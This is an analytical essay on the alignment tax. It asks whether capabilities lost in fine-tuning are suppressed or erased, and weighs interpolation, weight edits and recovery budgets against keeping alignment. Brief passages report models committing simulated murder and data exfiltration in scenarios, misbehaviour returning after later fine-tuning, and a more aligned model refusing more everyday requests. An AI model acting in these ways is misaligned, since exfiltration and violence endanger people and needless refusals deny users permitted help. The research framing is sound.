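A drop in performance can be partly suppression and partly loss, and the proportions change during training. Palit and colleagues repeated their small-transformer experiment with a more standard design that included MLP blocks, as most language models do. Recall of group A was lowest around step 30, at 54%, and removing the largest piece of each update raised it to 100%. After 1,200 steps, recall was 73%, and the same edit raised it only to 88%.

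At step 30, the model's score had dropped by 46 points, all because of suppression. At step 1,200, the score was down by only 27 points, but the edit could restore just 15 of them. The model may therefore have had more permanent damage at step 1,200, even though its score was higher.

The model had lost at most the other 12 points by then, because the edit had also become less accurate. The change it made to the old facts' internal states lined up almost perfectly with the shift at step 30 (a cosine of 0.97) but much less well at step 1,200 (0.49). In the design without MLP blocks, the edit raised recall from its lowest point of 12% to only 57%, although subtracting the shift from the answer scores restored nearly all of it. The falling recovery fractions for OLMo could have the same cause, so they don't show exactly how fast it lost its facts.

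A single verdict of "suppressed" or "lost" describes such a drop poorly. Suppose another aligned chemistry model has fallen from 80% to 60%, with 15 points suppressed and 5 lost. A few examples would raise it to about 75%, and from there it would improve as slowly as the never-learned control. A tester would call the skill suppressed if the target were 74%, but partly retained or lost if it were 78%. The full curve of score against budget is more informative than either verdict because it would show the bend near 75%.

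The tester should also say which checkpoint the result describes, and test several if they are available. The number of steps alone is a poor guide to when the collapse is deepest. When Palit and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size in the design without MLP blocks, the lowest point moved from step 34 to step 100, but each time the model had learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. That proportion was much higher when there were fewer new facts to learn.

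### Undoing most of the update

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, made almost the opposite edit. They kept the largest pieces of each update and removed the rest, which they regard as noise from training. For a square matrix, their rule removes every piece smaller than about 2.86 times the median size. In one matrix of a Llama model, it kept 30 of 3,072 pieces.

They fine-tuned two models separately on each of seven tasks and tested the 14 resulting models on nine other benchmarks. Fine-tuning lowered 30 of the 126 scores by at least three points and raised 55 by at least that much. On average, the edit restored 81% of the losses and kept 73% of those gains. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning restored 76% of the losses but kept only 56% of the gains. Both methods kept about 97% of the accuracy on the task each model was fine-tuned for.

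The largest drop came after Qwen3.5-4B trained on medical exam questions. Its score on school mathematics fell from 93.0% to 1.1%, and the edit brought it back to 81.6%. Before the edit, the model still solved 26% of the problems in Math-500, a harder test, which also suggests that it had kept its arithmetic. The prompt included eight worked examples for the school problems but none for Math-500, so the examples may have caused the low score on the school problems.

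Abro and Tahir also compared edits of roughly equal size on a Qwen model trained to work out what pronouns refer to. This training had lowered its school mathematics score from 93.0% to 57.1%. The table shows how much of the update's overall size each edit kept.

| Edit | Share of update kept | School mathematics | Pronoun task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 57.1% | 89.7% |
| Keep the largest pieces | 0.50 | 90.3% | 89.3% |
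| Average the two sets of weights | 0.50 | 91.1% | 85.7% |
| Keep the largest individual changes | 0.50 | 92.7% | 68.0% |
| Drop changes at random | 0.35 | 92.4% | 79.7% |

The mathematics score recovered no matter which part of the update the edit removed, even when it dropped changes at random. This is evidence that the damage was not only in the small changes. Keeping the largest changes does, however, preserve more of what the model gained from fine-tuning.

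Palit and colleagues restored old facts by removing the largest piece, while Abro and Tahir restored old skills by keeping it. Timing may explain the difference, since the largest piece carries the shift early in training and may mostly carry the new task later. The edits also differ greatly in size. At their standard setting, Abro and Tahir removed about 90% of the squared size of the update to the pronoun model, compared with 15% for OLMo.

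These experiments used ordinary fine-tuning. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, studied publicly released models before and after alignment training. They mixed the two sets of weights in varying proportions, a method called interpolation:

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{aligned}}$$

For their main results, they mixed the two models' weights along a slightly curved path, but mixing along a straight line gave nearly the same scores. Besides accuracy, they measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The table shows results for Google's Gemma 3 12B, with accuracy and calibration error measured on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam.

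| λ | Accuracy | Calibration error | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.219 | 40.7% |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% |
| 1 (aligned model) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% |

Moving a tenth of the way back to the base model recovered 64% of the lost accuracy and 20% of the lost calibration, while instruction following fell by less than a point. At λ = 0.4, the model had recovered 62% of the lost calibration, and its accuracy was 44.3%, higher than that of either original model. Restoring an old skill can't fully explain this accuracy, because the base model scored lower. Choosing the best λ after seeing the scores can't explain it either, because every mixture from λ = 0.1 to 0.7 scored higher than both originals.

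Interpolation also weakens the alignment. On ToxiGen, which tests whether a model avoids toxic text, the base model scored 43.2 and the aligned model 86.4. At λ = 0.9 the score was 58.2, so the mixture that recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy also lost about two thirds of the safety improvement. The result therefore doesn't show that the fully aligned model could reach the recovered accuracy. Hu and colleagues present interpolation as a way to reduce the alignment tax, not to find out what the aligned model retained.

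### What the original weights can supply

Interpolation can restore a skill that alignment training has completely erased. Suppose the base model gives the right answer to a chemistry question a score of 10 and every other answer 0, and alignment training sets all the scores to 0, so that no trace of the answer remains. If the scores depend linearly on the weights, an equal mixture of the two models gives the right answer a score of 5 and the others 0, so it answers correctly. A mixture with only a tenth of the base model also answers correctly, because the right answer scores 1 and the others 0. The recovery fraction would be 1, although the base model supplied the entire skill.

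The problem is more obvious when a method adds new weights. *HyperRepair* (2026) describes a repair that leaves the fine-tuned weights frozen and generates an extra pathway beside them, so a skill that returns may have come from the added pathway.

Removing a single direction is better evidence that the skill survived, because the edit is much more limited. Within any one matrix, it can change the output only along one fixed line. If fine-tuning had erased hundreds of unrelated facts separately, one such change could hardly restore them all, but it could cancel a single shift that was suppressing them all.

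For OLMo, however, the edit is large enough to contain the answers to all 422 tracked facts, so its size doesn't rule out that it supplies them. One piece from each of the 112 matrices comes to about 750,000 numbers, or 12 million bits at 16-bit precision. That is less than a thousandth of the full update, but the answers would fit into a few thousand bits. The better reason to doubt that the edit contains the answers is that the researchers chose each piece by its size alone, without using the old facts.

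The random control shows that changing the weights by that amount is not enough to revive the facts. But subtracting a random piece moves the weights slightly further from the original model, while removing the largest piece of the update moves them closer. A fairer control would shrink the whole update by about 8%, which removes the same 15% of its squared size. If recall stayed at 28%, moving closer to the original weights could not by itself explain the recovery, and the direction removed must matter.

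Another control is to try the edit on a model with known damage. Yang (2026), in *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, did this with a correction that doesn't use the original weights. The correction adds a fixed bonus or penalty to the scores of up to 4,096 common tokens and divides all scores by one number, the temperature. Yang fitted it to 14 models that had become worse than their base models at predicting web text. The bonuses and penalties alone recovered less than 10% of the loss in every model. With the temperature, the correction recovered up to 36% in models trained to follow instructions, but only about 1% in models trained further on mathematics.

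These figures exclude any benefit the same correction gave the base model, since fitting a model to web text can help even when there is nothing to recover. Yang also damaged a simulated model with random noise. The noise contained no shift for the correction to undo, but the correction still recovered 29% of the loss. The simulation is too different from the real models to set a threshold, but it shows that partial recovery doesn't prove the damage was a simple shift.

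For interpolation, the equivalent control is a model from which researchers have deliberately erased the skill. They would first confirm the erasure by checking that the model relearns the skill no faster than a model that never learned it, and then mix in the original weights. If the score recovered, a similar recovery in an aligned model would be no evidence that the skill had survived alignment training.

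The best evidence that the facts survived comes from tests that don't use the original weights. For facts hidden by training on invented people, the right answers kept their ranking within group A's half in the small transformer, and some recall returned without an edit in both the transformer and OLMo. For facts hidden by training on real products, the main evidence of survival is the edit itself. A held-out fine-tuning test on OLMo's old facts would show whether they can also be recovered without the original weights.

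## Deciding whether the tax is a permanent cost or an adjustable default

A skill can survive alignment training and still be out of reach for the people who want to use it. If restoring the skill takes far fewer resources than teaching it to a control model that never learned it, that suggests the skill survived. Even then, the loss is adjustable only for people who have the resources to restore it.

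Whether a capability is lost or suppressed doesn't determine whether a particular user can get it back. The department codes count as lost, but any company with 50 examples can restore them. The skill that takes 1,000 examples to restore counts as suppressed, so a customer with only 100 has to do without it even though the model still has it.

### Who can pay for the recovery

Someone using a chat window can change only the prompt. In the chemistry example, the best prompt recovers 10 of the 20 missing points, but only for users who know it. A company that builds a product on the model can add the prompt to every conversation, so its users benefit without knowing about it.

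A customer with fine-tuning access can upload examples and get back a private version of the model, usually without seeing the weights. Fine-tuned on 100 chemistry questions, the model reaches 78%. Fine-tuning may also be cheaper than prompting for heavy use. If the best prompt adds 500 tokens to each question, the customer pays for 500 million extra tokens over a million questions, but pays for training on the 100 questions only once.

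Anyone with the weights can train the model for as long as they like or edit the weights directly. If they also have the reference model, they can mix the two, as Hu and colleagues did, or send their chemistry questions to the reference model. Both options give up some of the alignment.

Only the developer can repeat the alignment training with different data or settings. Retraining costs far more than a prompt or a small fine-tuning run, but it changes the default for every user.

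Prasanna, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, tried several kinds of recovery on the same loss. ("SFT" is supervised fine-tuning.) They fine-tuned models on another model's answers to ordinary chat requests, which lowered some of the models' scores on difficult mathematics problems. They then tried to get the scores back in four ways:

- Drawing up to 64 answers to each problem, and counting it as solved if any was right, narrowed the gap to the original model but did not close it.
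- Starting each answer with text from the original Qwen model helped the damaged Qwen model much faster than it helped Llama models, so the text was doing more than giving away the solution.
- Reinforcement learning on olympiad problems worked inconsistently.
- Fine-tuning on a small number of the original model's own answers to chat requests usually restored the scores quickly.

A user who could only sample more answers from the trained model would report a lasting loss, while someone with answers saved from the original model would often report almost none. Customers can't collect those answers if the developer has withdrawn the original model, so access to it may matter more than money. The model here was trained to imitate another model, but alignment training would raise the same access problem.

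### Restoring the skill without losing the alignment

A recovery should count against the tax only if the model stays aligned. If the chemistry comes back only when the alignment goes, the missing points are the price of the alignment. The remaining tax is then

$$T = s_{\text{reference}} - \max_{r}\{\,s(r) : a(r) \ge a_{\text{aligned}} - \varepsilon\,\}$$

where r ranges over all the models that the tester can make within the budget, s is the score on the skill, a is a score for alignment, and ε is the largest fall in alignment that the tester will accept. With no budget, the only available model is the aligned one, and T is the ordinary alignment tax.

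*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) shows how much this condition can matter. De la Fuente and Conmy fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 9,963 answers that Claude Opus had written to reflect a philosophy of impermanence, meant to make a model less self-interested. They measured misbehaviour as the average rate of murder and exfiltration (smuggling data out) in simulated scenarios, and capability with GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions.

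| Training | GPQA Diamond | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Alignment examples | 48% | about 2% |
| Alignment examples, then the model's own answers | 71% | 41% |
| Alignment examples mixed with the model's own answers | 69% | 4% |

The model's "own answers" are responses Qwen3-32B wrote, before any of this training, to general requests unrelated to the philosophy. Adding them after the alignment training restored the full science score, but misbehaviour also returned to its original level. A tester who looked only at the science score would report that the tax had gone.

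Mixing in the same kind of answers from the start preserved nearly all of both the science score and the alignment, so this alignment didn't require the 22-point loss. But this option is available only to someone who can rerun the alignment training. The result also doesn't show that the model scoring 48% had kept its science knowledge, because the model scoring 69% came from a different training run.

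The better evidence that the model retained the capability is that training on general answers restored the score afterwards, since such answers are a poor way to teach graduate-level science. There was no control model that had never learned the capability, and the model that recovered came from an earlier run, so the direction of the change in that row is more reliable than the exact figures. The source of the answers also mattered. When de la Fuente and Conmy instead mixed in Claude Sonnet's answers to the same general requests, the model scored only 38.9% on GPQA Diamond, against 71.7% in the matching run with Qwen's answers. Misbehaviour stayed near zero in both runs.

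Some of the drop in score came from questions the model never finished. When alignment training updated all the weights, the aligned model gave a final answer to about 71% of the questions, compared with 98% for the original. Allowing longer answers didn't help. The aligned model was also less accurate than the original on the questions it did finish, so better scoring alone would not remove the loss.

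How well alignment survives later training depends on how the developer instilled it. De la Fuente and Conmy fine-tuned two publicly released models trained on this philosophy, using harmless general examples. At the worst point, the model that had learned only from example answers had lost 88% of its improvement in behaviour, while the one that had first trained on documents about the philosophy had lost 39%. These are single runs, but they suggest that sturdier alignment leaves a customer more room to restore a skill.

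A tester should measure alignment as carefully as skill. In one comparison, a gap of 8.3 points in misbehaviour shrank to 0.2 when both models were tested in the same session. The difference between 2% and 4% in the table is therefore too small to interpret, but the difference between 4% and 41% is large enough. The tester should test the model from before the recovery and the one from after it in the same session, and on more than one kind of behaviour, since a model might still behave well in these scenarios but not in others.

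### Losses that different training avoids

Training settings can account for much of a capability loss. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, fine-tuned three small models on medical calculations at two learning rates. The table gives the averages, with "General" combining instruction following, school mathematics and programming.

| Learning rate | Medical calculations | General |
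|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 55.8% | 38.1% |
| 0.000001 | 53.4% | 69.2% |

With the lower rate, the model scored 2.4 points lower on the new task but kept 31 more points of general capability. Someone who had tried only the higher rate might have concluded that learning medicine required losing those 31 points.

Lin and colleagues also derive a limit on the damage, under simplifying assumptions. If Δ is the improvement on the new task and λ is the size of each training step, the rise in loss on general text is at most

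$$k_1\,\Delta + k_2\,\Delta^2\lambda$$

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink only the part containing λ, so this result doesn't guarantee that they remove all the damage, and in the experiments they sometimes didn't. Nor does it prove that any damage is unavoidable, because it is an upper limit.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) found a similar pattern in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* when they trained a Qwen model to use software tools. One choice of settings scored 1.03 points lower than another on the new task, a difference of one question out of 97, but kept 9.27 more points on tests of earlier capabilities, such as programming and general knowledge.

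One proposal is to set a limit on forgetting first, then choose the settings that most improve performance on the new task within that limit. A customer restoring a model's chemistry ability can use the same rule, treating chemistry as the new task and alignment as what the model must not forget. Trying only one learning rate could make the alignment tax look much larger than it is.

Some trade-offs remained after this tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised scores on American bar exam questions by 23.3 points when Joshi and colleagues let earlier capabilities fall by 9.9 points, but by only 7.3 when they limited the fall to 3. Within the same 3-point limit, scores rose by 18.5 points with a method in which the model learns from its own answers, guided by a copy of itself that can see the demonstration. Even after carefully searching over settings, then, a tester can mistake one method's weakness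 for an unavoidable trade-off.

All this fine-tuning taught new tasks rather than alignment. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested alignment training directly in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* and found no loss of capability. They trained one model by reinforcement learning on a standard mixture of data, and another on the same mixture with 5% replaced by conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction.

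The model with trait training did better than the other model on 44 of 53 alignment tests. It also scored higher on GPQA Diamond (76.2% against 71.5%) and on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test (30.5% against 23.4%). Its small leads in competition mathematics and instruction following could be due to chance.

Jagadeesh and colleagues compared two models that had the same amount of training, and replacing some of one model's ordinary data with trait data didn't make it worse than the other on any measured capability. This doesn't show whether either model lost capabilities during the reinforcement learning. A developer deciding whether to include alignment data needs this comparison, but most studies of the tax make a different one.

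The model with trait training had worse default behaviour. It refused 2.7% of everyday chat requests, compared with 1.5% for the model without it. None of the four capability tests would reveal this difference.

Reinforcement learning may itself have helped, because it trains a model on answers the model has just written. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that it preserves earlier skills much better than supervised fine-tuning at similar performance on the new task, which they attributed to smaller changes in the probabilities of the model's answers. Joshi and colleagues dispute that training on the model's own answers prevents forgetting, because supervised fine-tuning caused little forgetting in several of their experiments once they had tuned it properly. Whichever explanation is right, a large tax under one training recipe is weak evidence that a large tax is unavoidable.

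### A ledger for the chemistry model

Suppose that fine-tuning on the 100 chemistry questions lowers the model's alignment score from 95 to 80, where the score is the percentage of test requests that the model handles as its developer wants. Gentler settings keep the alignment score at 94, but the chemistry score then reaches only 74%. Suppose also that the best prompt doesn't affect alignment.

| Budget | Chemistry | Alignment | Points still missing |
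|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 95 | 20 |
| Best prompt | 70% | 95 | 10 |
| 100 examples | 78% | 80 | 2 |
| 100 examples, alignment at least 94 | 74% | 94 | 6 |

Of the original 20 points, a prompt restores 10, and careful fine-tuning restores another 4 with alignment almost unchanged. A further 4 return only if the model becomes much less aligned. The last 2 don't return with 100 examples. Using 400 examples did bring the model back to 80%, but nobody has measured its alignment after that, so those 2 points can't yet be counted as adjustable.

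The earlier conclusion that the skill was suppressed still holds, but the ledger shows that the methods tried so far can't recover all of it while keeping the alignment. Measuring the tax in bits would also require counting only programs that keep the alignment, since a short program that restores the chemistry skill may undo the alignment too.

The table below sorts the same 20 points by different criteria. For the comparison with the control, "permanent" means lost and "adjustable" means suppressed, which is how people often read those results.

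| Criterion | Permanent | Adjustable | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default score only | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Best prompt | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost compared with the control | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| 100 examples, alignment ignored | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| 100 examples, alignment at least 94 | 4 | 14 | 2 |

Points that a prompt fails to restore are undetermined, because a stronger method may restore them. The 4 points labeled permanent in the last row are permanent only for a customer who has 100 examples and uses the methods tried so far. If the developer reran the alignment training and got a model that scored 79% in chemistry and 94 in alignment, that would show that 19 of the 20 points were adjustable, but only by the developer.

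The required alignment score also has to allow for noise. If the alignment test has 1,000 requests, a score of 95 has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so chance could easily explain a fall to 94 but not a fall to 80. Like the target level, the required score has to be set before the recovery test.

### Is a recoverable loss a cost?

One view is that only default behaviour matters, because most users never do the work of recovering a lost capability. If 5% of users know the best chemistry prompt, the average score rises from 60% to 60.5%, and the average user is still missing 19.5 points. Similarly, a person who gets one of the 12 extra refusals may be able to rephrase the request, but many people will give up. Ouyang and colleagues worried that capability losses would push people towards unaligned models, and people who choose between models by trying them out will mostly see the defaults.

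The opposing view is that a recoverable loss comes from a bad default setting and shouldn't be counted as part of the alignment tax. The distinction matters because a developer who believes that alignment lowers a model's score by 20 points may weaken the safety training, when adding a sentence to every prompt would have recovered half of those points. Lin and colleagues similarly preserved 31 points by lowering the learning rate, although a developer has to make that change before the loss occurs.

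A developer can also build the setting in deliberately. Prasanna and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of data with two labels, "mode A" and "mode B", and it got worse at mathematics only when the prompt contained the mode B label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a related technique, in which a model is aligned only while a safety flag is on and researchers turn the flag off to run benchmarks. The resulting scores show what the model can still do, but they can't support a claim that alignment doesn't hurt performance, because the model isn't aligned during the test.

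The default view is right about what users lose today, but it is a poor guide to what alignment requires because it doesn't distinguish a loss that a prompt can fix from one that nobody can fix. The setting view is a better guide to what alignment requires, provided that the alignment stays intact and someone can actually change the setting. In the chemistry example, users currently lose 20 points, and at most 6 of those must be lost to keep the alignment score at 94. Calling the other 14 "only a setting" is fair to the alignment method, but users still lose them until somebody changes the default.

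### What the name does to the number

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* counts a loss as alignment tax if the skill is suppressed and as forgetting if it is erased, so the reported tax depends on how hard the tester tries to recover the skill. For the chemistry model's 20-point loss, a tester who used only a prompt would report 10 points of tax and 10 of forgetting, while one who used 100 examples would report 18 points of tax and 2 of forgetting.

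Better recovery therefore makes the tax look larger, even though the model is the same. If "tax" meant the points still missing, it would fall from 10 to 2 instead. Kim and colleagues call the whole drop catastrophic forgetting, so they would report 20 points of it both times.

The guide's distinction is useful, but its formula for forgetting doesn't establish that distinction. The formula requires only that training on a new task greatly raises the loss on an old one, yet the guide describes the old knowledge as destroyed. The facts that Palit and colleagues tracked could meet that condition at the lowest point of the collapse, but many came back. The guide also treats a skill as forgotten if many worked examples in the prompt fail to restore it, although fine-tuning can bring out skills that such prompts don't.

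The guide's practical advice still uses the ordinary definition. It recommends stopping reinforcement learning when the tax exceeds an acceptable level, typically a 2–5% fall on MMLU. This is a fall in the default score, measured without testing how much of it is suppression. Applying the threshold under the guide's own definition would require recovery tests throughout training.

### What a report of the tax should state

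- The reference model, with its score by default and with the same help that the aligned model received.
- The drop in the default score.
- The points still missing at each budget, and who has the access needed to use that budget.
- What a never-learned control needed to make the same improvement.
- The alignment score before and after each recovery, and the lowest score that the tester agreed in advance to accept.
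- The recovery methods and settings tried, including those that failed.
- Whether a different alignment run avoided the loss while achieving the same alignment score.
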